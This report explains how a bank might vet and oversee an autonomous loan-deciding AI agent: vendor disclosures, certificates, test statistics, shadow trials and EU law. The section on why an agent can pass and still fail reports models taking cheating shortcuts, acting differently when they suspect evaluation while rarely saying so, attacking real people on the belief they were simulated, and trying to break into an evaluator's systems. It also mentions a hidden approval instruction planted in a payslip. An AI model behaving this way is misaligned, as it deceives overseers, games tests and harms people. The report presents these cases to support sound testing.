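# How organisations build trust in autonomous AI agents: transparency, decision records and human oversight

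## What it means to trust an AI agent

An AI agent is a computer system in which an AI model chooses its own steps and uses tools to complete a task. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent can query a database, fill in a form, send a message or move money, often without anyone approving each action. Organisations use agents to update customer records, answer support requests and process documents, and some have begun to use them for decisions that matter a lot to the people they affect. Trust then becomes a practical problem, because the organisation has to answer for decisions that none of its staff made.

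Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, divides an agent into four parts. The model is the trained AI. The harness is the instructions and guardrails the model works under, such as a rule to flag any expense over a hundred dollars. The tools are the services it can use, such as email or accounting software. The environment is where the agent runs, which determines the files and systems it can reach. Public debate tends to focus on the model, but a good model with a carelessly designed harness or too much access can still do damage.

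An agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts its plan, repeating this loop until it finishes or needs a person. In Anthropic's example, an agent is filing receipts from a business trip when the company's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent has no record of the cap, so it pauses to ask whether it should fetch the expense policy, and with permission it adds the rule to its plan, though nobody scripted these steps. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) write in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that the human keeps "goal autonomy" while the agent gets "solution autonomy". Solution autonomy makes an agent useful, but it also allows the agent to do things its owner neither wanted nor expected.

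### A bank buys a loan agent

For example, a bank might buy an agent to decide personal loan applications. The vendor supplies the model and most of the harness. The bank adds its lending policy and connects three tools, which fetch an applicant's credit file, search the policy and write the outcome into the loan system. A woman applies for €8,000. The agent reads her application, fetches her file and finds a missed payment that she left off the form. It searches the policy, finds that a single missed payment more than two years old does not count, checks the date and approves the loan. If the missed payment had been more recent, the agent might have refused the loan or passed the case to a person.

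This is modest work for an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used products. It did not try to settle what an agent is, but one of its tests was whether a system could reliably make three tool calls on its own. The loan agent makes three on an easy case. The example is also close to what banks already do. Wells Fargo has used agents to re-underwrite 15 years of archived loan documents, according to Capgemini Research Institute's *Rise of agentic AI* (2025).

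How much the bank lets the agent do is separate from how capable the agent is. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make deliberately for any given set of capabilities. Its five levels range from a user who directs every step to one who only observes. The bank could have the agent draft recommendations for a clerk to sign, or let it settle every case while the clerk watches a dashboard. The second arrangement would require much more trust in the agent, even with the same model and tools.

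### Who can see what

Four parties matter here. The vendor develops or sells the agent. The buyer, in this case the bank, uses it under its own authority. The human overseer, a clerk in the lending department, can monitor the agent and stop, change or reverse what it does. The end user is the applicant. The EU's AI Act calls the vendor the "provider" and the bank the "deployer", but Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for an intermediary firm that adapts someone else's model for a particular use.

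The vendor knows how it built the agent and where the agent tends to fail, but it knows much less about what happens after the sale. Anthropic ran into this limit when it studied its own customers' agents for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It had almost a million tool calls but could not reliably link separate requests into one run of an agent. It also could not tell whether the financial trades in the data were real or simulated, or whether a person later reviewed an action. A vendor with such limited information can't vouch for the bank's oversight.

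The bank has the opposite problem. It knows its customers, its policy and its repayment figures, but it cannot inspect the model and may not see all the instructions the model receives. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model's developer writes the first layer of instructions and companies further along add their own, with each generally seeing only what it wrote. The researchers also gave six commercial models information about people's demographic group and tested how it affected the way the models ranked people for resources. The effect could be larger when the information was in the system's instructions than when it was in the user's message. An instruction the bank has never seen could therefore, in principle, change who gets a loan.

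Buyers also have trouble keeping track of the technology their own organisations use. IBM (2026), which sells AI to businesses, surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives. Two-thirds of the chief information and technology officers said they had to answer for AI systems they did not fully control, and 70% of the executives said teams were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track.

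The clerk sees what the bank's software displays, which is probably the cases the agent refers and a few lines of reasons for each. If the agent refuses someone without referring the case, the clerk may never know about it. The applicant sees a form and then a letter. She may not know that an AI was involved, since Staufer and colleagues found no documented default disclosure of AI involvement for 21 of the 30 agents they studied. Platforms for businesses generally leave it to the buyer to tell people.

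### Trust is an attitude, reliance is conduct

A person trusts an AI agent, in the sense that matters here, when they expect it to perform well and could be harmed if it fails. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) argues that there is no trust where a person perceives no risk, and uses lending as an illustration. A loan officer who uses an AI credit score risks lending to a borrower who defaults, while the applicant risks being refused a loan she deserves or charged a higher interest rate on it. Both may trust the same system to do different things.

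For this reason they describe trust as trust in a "contract", a specific commitment that the person expects the system to keep. The bank might trust the agent to predict defaults but not to treat two similar applicants alike. Asking whether someone trusts the agent is therefore useful only if the question specifies what they would trust it to do.

Reliance means acting on what an agent says or does, whatever one's attitude to it. It often accompanies trust, so the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a bank clerk thinks the agent misreads the accounts of self-employed applicants, but she signs most of its recommendations because the bank expects her to clear forty a day. She relies on the agent heavily without trusting it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) allows for this case, in which someone has little trust in a system but may have to rely on it. A colleague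 who thinks the agent is excellent might still rework every file by hand because the rules require it. If the bank looks only at how often clerks accept the agent's recommendations, it will wrongly conclude that the first clerk trusts the agent and the second doesn't.

Some philosophers would say that trust is the wrong attitude to have towards a machine such as an AI agent. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) sets out the case. For Annette Baier, trusting someone means relying on their good will and not only on their dependable habits. For Russell Hardin, it requires believing that the other person's interests include your own. Software seems to have neither good will nor interests of the relevant kind. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp reply that artefacts have functions and functions bring norms, so an artefact can meet its obligations or fail to. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) rejects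 this, arguing that a tool does not have the kind of commitments that trustworthiness requires.

This dispute probably matters less for the bank than it first appears. People clearly do hold the thinner attitude, in which they expect the agent to perform well and are at risk if it performs badly, and it affects what they do. If the richer kind of trust requires someone who can owe an obligation, it can be placed in the bank, which owes the applicant fair treatment, or in the vendor, which owes the bank a product that works as described.

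On a larger scale, surveys of companies show trust in agents falling while use of them grows, although the firms behind the surveys have something to sell. Capgemini, a consulting company that helps clients adopt AI, asked executives whether they agreed that they could trust a fully autonomous agent for enterprise use. In June 2024, 43% of 1,031 executives agreed. In April 2025, 27% of 1,500 did. (The Capgemini Research Institute's report gives the later figure as 22% in its text but 27% in its chart, as does its web page.) Over about the same period, the share of organisations at least piloting agents rose from 10% to more than a third.

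In the institute's data, 47% of organisations already implementing agents reported above-average trust, compared with 37% of those still exploring them. This fits poorly with the institute's suggestion that experience has made people warier. Perhaps organisations that trust agents adopt them sooner, or perhaps using agents increases trust. The 2024 and 2025 figures also come from separate samples, so some of the fall in trust may just reflect who answered.

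Harvard Business Review Analytic Services questioned 603 business and technology leaders in a July 2025 survey sponsored by Amazon Web Services and Workato, which sells automation software. Only 6% of companies fully trusted agents to run core business processes on their own (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Only 6% of companies fully trust AI agents*). Another 43% trusted them with limited or routine tasks, and 39% kept them to supervised uses or non-core processes. This looks more like trust that varies with the task than general distrust, especially as 72% thought the benefits of agents outweighed the risks.

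The widest gap between trust and access appears in Kyndryl's *People Readiness Report* (2026), for which Edelman Intelligence surveyed 1,100 business and technology leaders in eight countries. Kyndryl runs computer systems for large organisations and sells advice on managing them. A quarter of the leaders completely trusted AI systems operating without human oversight. Two-thirds had already given AI autonomous read and write access to their core systems, the trade publication CIO Dive reported. If both figures cover the same respondents, at least four in ten granted that access without complete trust.

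Giving an agent access without trusting it completely needn't be reckless. Complete trust is a very high standard, and a sensible bank could grant access because it has limited what the agent may do and has someone watching it. But only a third of the organisations told Kyndryl that they had clear policies on which decisions AI can and can't make. By the same arithmetic, at least about a third of all the organisations had granted access without such a policy, and the share could be much higher.

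### When trust is warranted

None of these surveys measured how well the agents worked, so we cannot tell from them whether 6% or 27% is too little trust or too much. To judge that, we need to know the agents' trustworthiness, meaning the properties of an agent and its supervision that would justify people's trust in it. The definition includes supervision because applicants may still get sound decisions from a mediocre agent if a competent clerk reliably catches its mistakes.

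An applicant can easily trust an agent that doesn't deserve it. Suppose the loan agent often confuses people who share a name and a former address. A man applies through the bank's well-designed website and gets a courteous refusal based on somebody else's debts. He assumes the computer's information was correct and doesn't appeal, which removes the best chance of correcting the error.

Trust and trustworthiness can each be high or low, which gives four combinations:

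| | The agent and its supervision are trustworthy | They are not |
|---|---|---|
| **High trust** | The agent settles routine cases, and settles them well | Wrong decisions go out and few people check or appeal |
| **Low trust** | Clerks redo sound work and applicants wait longer | The bank keeps the agent away from real applicants |

Jacovi and colleagues use the established terms for the two mismatches: misuse, when trust exceeds trustworthiness, and disuse, when trustworthiness exceeds trust. The bottom right-hand corner, where an organisation distrusts an untrustworthy agent, is a good outcome given the agent. A bank that distrusts a bad agent is right to do so, and raising its confidence without improving the agent would do harm.

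High trust in a trustworthy agent, the top left-hand corner, is not enough as a goal because it can still be luck. Suppose the clerks trust the agent because its screens look professional, and the agent happens to be good because the vendor had a large budget and spent it on both the screens and the model. The clerks are right to trust the agent, but their trust doesn't depend on how good it is, so if the vendor later swaps in a worse model behind the same screens, they will trust it just as much.

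Trust in a system is warranted if it rests on the system's actual trustworthiness and would fall if the system became less trustworthy. Jacovi and colleagues propose testing this by measuring people's trust, changing how trustworthy the system is, for instance by deliberately handicapping it, and measuring their trust again. The more their trust changes, the more of it was warranted. The bank could try this on a batch of old applications whose outcomes it knows. If the clerks are as confident in the handicapped agent as in the real one, their confidence comes from something other than the agent's performance.

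Warranted trust, on the same account, can come from two kinds of evidence. The first is the system's reasoning. A person sees how the system reached a decision and recognises it as a proper way to decide. This works only if the person sees the true process and knows enough about lending to judge it. The second is the system's behaviour, as shown by test cases, actual use or the word of an expert who has examined the system. A loan applicant can usually rely only on the expert's word, so her trust can be warranted only if the expert has examined the system properly.

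Evidence from an agent's behaviour is also only as reliable as the test that produced it. A vendor might show a bank that its agent decided 98% of ten thousand loan applications correctly. If those applications came mostly from salaried employees and the bank lends mostly to the self-employed, the bank has learned very little about how the agent would handle its applicants.

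## What a buyer can learn before deployment

Before the loan agent decides a real application, the bank can gather evidence from the vendor's documents, from certificates and audits by outside firms, and from its own tests. It will know much more after a year of use, but by then a faulty agent will have refused people it should have accepted. The bank also has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract.

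### What vendors disclose

Staufer and colleagues' AI Agent Index records what developers make public about their products. They screened 95 candidates and kept 30 general-purpose agents that could work with little supervision and needed no programming to set up. Each also had to attract wide public interest or come from a large or prominent developer. Thirteen of the 30 are platforms for automating business tasks, twelve are chat assistants with tools, and five mainly operate a browser or a whole device.

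The researchers filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents, 1,350 in total, on subjects ranging from the developer's legal identity to how a user can stop the agent. Seven of them divided the work by subject, so that the same person would judge, for example, the safety testing of every agent. They relied on public documentation, demonstrations and papers, and did not run experiments. They wrote "None found" where they could find no public information, and "None" only where they could confirm that something was absent. At least one other researcher reviewed each entry, the team settled 37 discrepancies by discussion, and they then used GPT-5.2 to check for remaining errors. The companies then had four weeks to send corrections. Only 23% responded at all, and the researchers received substantive comments on only four agents.

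Eight of the 45 fields concern safety. They cover guardrails, isolation of the agent from other systems, the risks the developer assessed, the results of its own safety tests, outside testing, benchmark scores, schemes for reporting flaws, and known incidents. Vendors publish much less about safety than about other aspects of their agents. Across the 30 agents, the researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields (56%), compared with about 8% of all other fields. Business platforms, the closest in the Index to what the bank is buying, had the highest share of empty safety fields, at 66%.

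Only four agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use (the figure is two in a case study in the same paper). According to the AI Agent Index's website, 13 agents had frontier levels of autonomy, so nine of those had no such evaluation. Leon Staufer, who led the work, said in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (2026) that many developers focus on the model's safety and disclose little or nothing about the agent they build on it.

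Testing the model is not enough for the bank's purposes. The loan agent's vendor might show that its model rarely invents facts when it answers general questions. Those questions didn't involve a credit file, a lending policy or a tool that writes to the bank's loan system, and a mistake in handling any of these could lead to a wrongful refusal. Even the best-documented product in the Index leans on its model's paperwork. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, but in four of them the entry simply cites the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the model underneath. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks.)

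The gaps are in public information, so some of these vendors may have run good tests without publishing the results. The Index also excludes specialised products, so a loan agent would not have qualified for it. A bank with a contract to sign can ask for more than a researcher sending emails can, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary, in addition to any documents the law requires the vendor to supply. The bank could use the eight safety fields as a questionnaire, and for each answer it should ask whether the vendor tested the whole agent or only the model.

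The AI Agent Index can't show whether vendors have become more open since then, because its *Further Details* page still gives 31 December 2025 as the date of its snapshot. Some later documents are detailed, such as the system card that Anthropic published in November 2026 for its models Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through it section by section. The card has a chapter on the safety of agents, including their resistance to prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads), and it covers a capabilities report by METR, an outside testing organisation. But Anthropic was already among the most open developers in 2025, and the card is about models, so it is no evidence that the companies building products on top of those models now disclose more.

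### What outsiders check

A vendor may also offer the bank a certificate or an auditor's report. The assessors look at very different things for each, although sales staff can easily make the two sound interchangeable.

| Check | Who pays | What the assessor examines | Version covered | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The vendor | How the vendor manages AI across the organisation | No particular version of the agent | Whether the agent decides loans properly |
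| SOC 2 report | The vendor | Controls over the vendor's service, such as data security | The service at a given date or over a given period | Risks specific to agents, unless the vendor included them |
| AIUC-1 certificate | The vendor | One agent's safeguards, and its behaviour under attack | The agent and set-up that the vendor put in scope | Later versions, and the bank's own policy and tools |
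| Test of the product | The vendor, the buyer or a public body | What the agent does in chosen cases | The exact version in the test | Later versions, and cases nobody tried |

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. According to the *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* from LRQA, a certification company, the auditor checks on the main visit that the client has put its policies into practice, has a planned approach to improvement, and has carried out at least one internal audit and management review. An auditor could confirm all of that without watching the loan agent decide an application. Accreditation bodies can, however, assess the organisations that issue these certificates against a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025).

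For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a service company's controls under a scheme of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The report can help a bank that is about to send credit files to a vendor, since it can cover matters such as who at the vendor has access to them. It doesn't normally cover the risk that an agent will take actions nobody authorised. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, advises auditors of AI applications to check whether any such report had AI-specific risks in its scope. The vendor also picks the auditor, and Lenny Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* warns that audit firms compete for repeat business and that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have threatened the credibility of SOC reports.

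AIUC-1 comes closest of the three to covering what the bank wants to know. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched it in 2025 with more than 50 controls specifically for AI agents. *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC authorised, describes the process, which usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC's staff look for gaps in the vendor's safeguards and help the vendor to close them. AIUC then attacks the agent with prompt injections and similar tricks, and tests for invented facts, data leaks and unsafe use of tools. Finally, the auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms.

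AIUC writes the standard, authorises the auditors, helps the vendor prepare, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. Schellman stresses that it acts only as an independent assessor, but its independence doesn't remove AIUC's conflict of interest. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings became inflated. AIUC's founders reply that lax certification would cost them money through insurance losses. This argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC would bear itself, so a buyer should ask about AIUC's share.

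The scope of the certificate probably matters more to the bank than the conflict of interest. AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent, so the vendor decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data. Nine of the 30 agents in the Index let customers choose among models from different developers, so two customers of the same certified product could be running different models. Zeltser advises buyers to find out exactly which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the auditor covered. They should also ask for the latest quarterly retest, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Some requirements on safety and on harm to society can be met with documents alone, so the bank should ask what testing supports those documents. It should also check whether anyone tested for unfair treatment of applicants. This is one of a lender's main worries, but it does not appear in Schellman's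 summary of the six areas AIUC-1 covers.

A test of the product gives the bank the most direct evidence, if the bank can see how the tester did it. HubSpot, for example, had an outside firm test its Breeze agents for security weaknesses, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results. The bank should ask who chose the cases, how many there were, which version the tester used and how the agent failed. If the vendor paid for the test and controls the report, the bank may see only favourable reports. Commissioning its own test would cost more but avoid this problem.

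### What to put in the contract

A certificate covers the agent as it was when it was certified, but the bank will depend on the agent for years. The contract therefore needs to give the bank a way to find out what the agent did and whether the vendor has changed it.

The bank should first make sure that it can obtain a trace for every application. A trace is the time-ordered record of the agent's prompts, outputs, tool calls and results, and the product may not create one. Staufer and colleagues found detailed traces for only 10 of 30 agents, and for many of the business platforms they couldn't tell from public information whether a customer could monitor individual runs. The contract should list what the vendor will record, how long it will keep the records and in what format it will hand them over. Access should continue after the contract ends, because an applicant may complain about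 a refusal after the bank has moved to another vendor.

The bank also needs notice of changes, defined broadly, because a new line in the vendor's instructions or a different version of a tool could alter decisions as much as a new model. Thirty days' notice would be of little use if the vendor switched every customer on the same day without letting them try the new version first. A better clause would let the bank test the new version while the old one keeps working, and refuse the change if the results are worse. But nearly all the agents in the Index depend on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and a vendor can't keep a rented model running after its developer withdraws it, so the bank should ask what notice the vendor itself gets.

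A right to audit would let the bank, or an expert it appoints, inspect the vendor's records and test the agent. A vendor with hundreds of customers may offer a certificate instead, to avoid hundreds of inspections. A certificate could be acceptable for routine matters, provided the bank keeps the right to investigate after a serious error and to test the live version whenever it likes. The right to audit is unlikely to cover the company that made the underlying model unless the vendor has negotiated that for its customers. All these clauses also need a consequence if the vendor breaks them, such as letting the bank suspend the agent or end the contract without a penalty.

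### What a clean test result proves

Suppose the bank tests the rule that the agent must never refuse someone because of another person's debts. It runs the agent on 300 past applications, checks every decision and finds no violations. Violations too rare to appear in that test could still occur among the 50,000 applications the bank expects the agent to decide each year.

Let *p* be the agent's true rate of violations. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting 300 clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The usual way to find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is to set this chance equal to 5% and solve for *p*:

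(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The 95% upper bound is therefore just under 1%. An agent with a higher violation rate would break the rule at least once in more than 95% of such tests. But 1% of 50,000 is 500, so the clean result is compatible with about 500 people a year losing a loan because of someone else's debts. The true number may be zero, but the test is too small to show it.

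A handy approximation is to divide three by the number of clean trials, which shows how slowly the bound falls:

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound | Violations still possible in 50,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 1% | about 500 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 50 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | about 5 |

A bad agent can also pass by luck. If the true rate were 0.5%, or 250 violations a year, the agent would still have a 22% chance of getting through 300 trials without one. If the bank found one violation in the 300, the upper bound would rise to about 1.6%, or nearly 800 violations a year. The vendor would probably offer to fix the fault and run the same 300 cases again. The bank needs new cases for the second test, because the vendor would have adjusted the agent to the old ones and a clean result on them would be much weaker evidence.

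The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the applications the agent will get. If the bank makes 300 test files by changing the names on ten old ones, it has much closer to ten trials than 300. Overall results can also hide problems in a subgroup. If only 30 of the 300 applicants are self-employed, a clean result for them gives an upper bound of about 9.5%, which would allow around 475 violations among 5,000 self-employed applicants a year.

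Some violations only show up when the bank compares cases. A refusal may look reasonable until the bank sees that the agent accepted a similar person of a different age. The bank can test for this by submitting the same application twice with only the age changed. It needs to do this for many applications because a model's answers can vary between runs even when the application stays the same. To test for fraud, the bank needs people who actively try to fool the agent. An applicant might hide an instruction to approve the loan in an uploaded payslip, and if the trick works, other people will copy it. The bank can't predict how often that would happen from the failure rate among ordinary applicants.

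### Why an agent can pass and still fail later

The arithmetic applies only to the version that the bank tested, and successive versions of a model can behave very differently. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test of two Anthropic models on a task where a shortcut offered an easy way to cheat. Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 57% of runs and its successor, Fable 5.2, in 34%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and the task was very different from a loan decision. The newer model cheated less often in this case, but a buyer can't count on that. A bank that had tested only the older version would have had a poor idea of how the newer one behaved.

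Live cases also differ from test cases. Past applications reflect past economic conditions, and the bank has usually tidied up the files since. Past applications also provide correct answers only for the people the bank lent to, because it never learns whether those it refused would have repaid. If the agent approves someone whom a clerk turned down in 2023, the bank can't tell from the old file whether the agent or the clerk was right.

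Models may also suspect that they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines leading models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The figure covers one model in one test, and a model can consider the possibility without believing it. Still, it suggests that a bank testing an agent built on this kind of model shouldn't assume the agent takes the test for real work.

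The bank can't rule this out by searching the agent's written reasoning for the word "test". *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, cites AISI's testing of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

An agent's suspicion that it is being tested matters to a buyer only if it changes what the agent does, and the evidence on this is mixed. In peralice's experiment, adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but made little difference to Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Anthropic's investigators judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema,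 2026) criticises the company for saying little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave badly. During an AISI security test in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said this would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought that nothing was real. A bank should therefore take a failed test at face value and be more sceptical of a pass.

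An agent may even pass by cheating. AISI describes a test that its staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. If the bank leaves the correct decisions in a folder that the loan agent can open, a perfect score may show only that the agent found the folder. The bank should keep the answers out of reach and read a sample of the traces from successful runs. It should also make the cases realistic, with genuine documents arriving through the usual channel, rather than use applicants with placeholder names and round salaries.

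### Running the agent without letting it act

The bank can avoid some of these problems by trying the agent on live applications while its clerks still make every decision, which engineers often call shadow mode. Each new application goes to both a clerk and the agent, and the clerk decides without seeing the agent's answer. The agent fetches the credit file and searches the policy as usual, but the bank replaces the tool that writes to the loan system with one that only records what the agent tried to write. The replacement should return the same confirmation as the real tool, since an error message could change what the agent does next or reveal that it is in a trial.

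A second member of staff then reviews every case where the agent and the clerk disagree. Some of these disagreements will be the clerk's mistakes. The reviewer should also check a random sample of the cases where they agree, because both may have missed the same thing. At 50,000 applications a year, the bank would have 3,000 live cases in about three weeks. If it checked all of them and found no violations, it could lower the upper bound on the violation rate to about 0.1%. These cases would also come from the bank's current applicants, with their odd documents and half-finished forms, and would contain fewer clues that the agent was on trial.

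The trial is only a partial remedy. If the agent needs to ask an applicant a question, nobody can reply, so the trial reveals little about longer cases. Defaults can take years to appear, and the bank will see them only among the applicants its clerks approved. The trial also doesn't test the supervision the bank plans to use later. Clerks decide every case themselves during the trial, and they may catch fewer errors when they review the agent's decisions instead.

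The bank might next let the agent decide small loans, with a clerk signing off each one, and then widen its authority in steps. If the vendor changes the model, the bank should run a new trial before the new version decides anything.

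## Legal and ethical limits, and how an agent is held to them

Before the agent decides even small loans, the bank has to define what the agent must never do. Some of these limits come from the law and others from the bank's own view of fair lending. In the EU, most AI-specific law does not yet apply to lenders, but data protection law already restricts which decisions a bank can fully automate.

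### What the EU AI Act will require

The AI Act reserves its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as the loan agent, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission had wanted the start date to depend on technical standards being ready. Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates, so the duties will start in December 2027 even if the standards are late.

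Some agents may be exempt from the duties for longer. The amended Article 111 exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the start date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Cooley, another law firm, reads this as covering later copies of the same product, so even a bank that buys in 2028 might get an exempt agent. Article 111 doesn't specify whether a new underlying model counts as a significant change. It probably would if it altered how the agent decides loans, but a vendor would have an incentive to argue otherwise. The bank can avoid this dispute by writing the duties into its contract now.

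Most of the duties fall on the vendor, but the bank can unintentionally become the legal "provider". Under Article 25 of the Act, this happens if a company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose. A bank that bought an ordinary office assistant and used it to decide loan applications would have to supply the logs, instructions and oversight features itself.

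The vendor's first relevant duty is to build the agent so that it can log events automatically throughout its life. The European Commission's *Article 12* lists three purposes for these logs: they should help people identify risks and substantial modifications, help the vendor monitor its product after the sale, and help the buyer monitor it in use. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, the Act also lists what the logs must contain, including the start and end time of each use. It has no such list for a loan agent, and the appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. A vendor could therefore comply in good faith and still leave out something the bank needs, such as which version of the lending policy the agent read.

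Under Article 13, the agent must come with instructions that state its purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it could endanger people's rights, and the means of overseeing it. These instructions would fill many of the gaps that Staufer and colleagues found in vendors' public documents. But the vendor must report the agent's performance for specific groups only "when appropriate", and explain how to collect and read the logs only "where relevant". Both requirements clearly apply to a loan agent, and the bank should say so in writing before the vendor decides what to include.

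Article 14 requires the agent to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. The clerks must be able to understand what the agent can and can't do, interpret its output, override or reverse a decision, and stop the agent safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The article doesn't require a person to approve each loan. Only biometric identification needs separate confirmation by two people, and that rule has exceptions. European standards bodies are working on a separate standard for oversight.

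Article 26 sets out the bank's own duties. The bank must follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Where it controls the agent's input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. If the bank has reason to think that the agent presents a risk to people's health, safety or rights, it must stop using the agent and tell the vendor and the authorities. It must also tell applicants that they are subject to a high-risk AI system. A bank satisfies the general duty to monitor the agent by complying with the existing rules on its internal governance.

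Firms often have less proof of oversight than they think. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies assume an organisational chart is enough. It recommends recording who reviews the system, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and how problems are escalated.

The bank must also keep the agent's logs for at least six months, "to the extent such logs are under their control". Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces a matching duty for vendors, with the same qualification. If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor may hold most of the trace and the bank only the result. The bank could not then reconstruct a refusal without the vendor's help, even if both kept every log they control. Six months is a minimum, because the period must suit the system's purpose. A personal loan can run for five years and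 a refused applicant may complain after a year, so the bank will usually need to keep the logs for longer, within the limits of data protection law.

### The draft logging standards

Two standards should settle some of what Article 12 leaves open. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for logging by AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a European draft that builds on it and ties it to the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the text of the European draft, went out for comment in May 2026. It sets requirements for choosing which events to log, reassessing that choice over time, and storing and protecting the logs. It groups the events by the purposes in the Act, with one group for events that help the buyer monitor the system.

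*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that neither standard was final on 5 June. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final draft stage, while the European document was at the earlier enquiry stage. The European draft carries a warning that it may change without notice and should not be referred to as a European Standard.

The European Commission's *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes* explains that a system is presumed to meet the law's requirements if it complies with a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal. An authority that disagreed would have to prove its case. A draft standard gives the vendor no such protection, so the bank learns very little from a sales document promising logs "in line with prEN 18229-1". It would learn more by asking for the complete log of one test application and trying to work out from it what the agent did.

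### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right covers decisions based on most kinds of high-risk system, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A refused loan could qualify. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision.

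It is unclear whether applicants can use this right yet. The 2026 regulation postponed the parts of the Act that classify high-risk systems and set duties for them. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But a bank could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply in December 2027, so Article 86 covers nothing before then.

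This uncertainty matters less for loans than it seems, because Article 86 applies only where no other EU law gives the same right, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) largely does. Its Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is one of the regulation's examples. A bank may still automate such decisions if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if a law authorises it, or if she gives explicit consent. When the bank relies on the contract or on consent, she can give her side, contest the outcome and demand that a person intervene.

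If the bank's clerks approve whatever the agent recommends, the bank would have a weak case for claiming that people made the decisions and that Article 22 doesn't apply. Guidelines endorsed by the EU's data protection authorities require meaningful involvement by a person with the authority to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that even producing a credit score can be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

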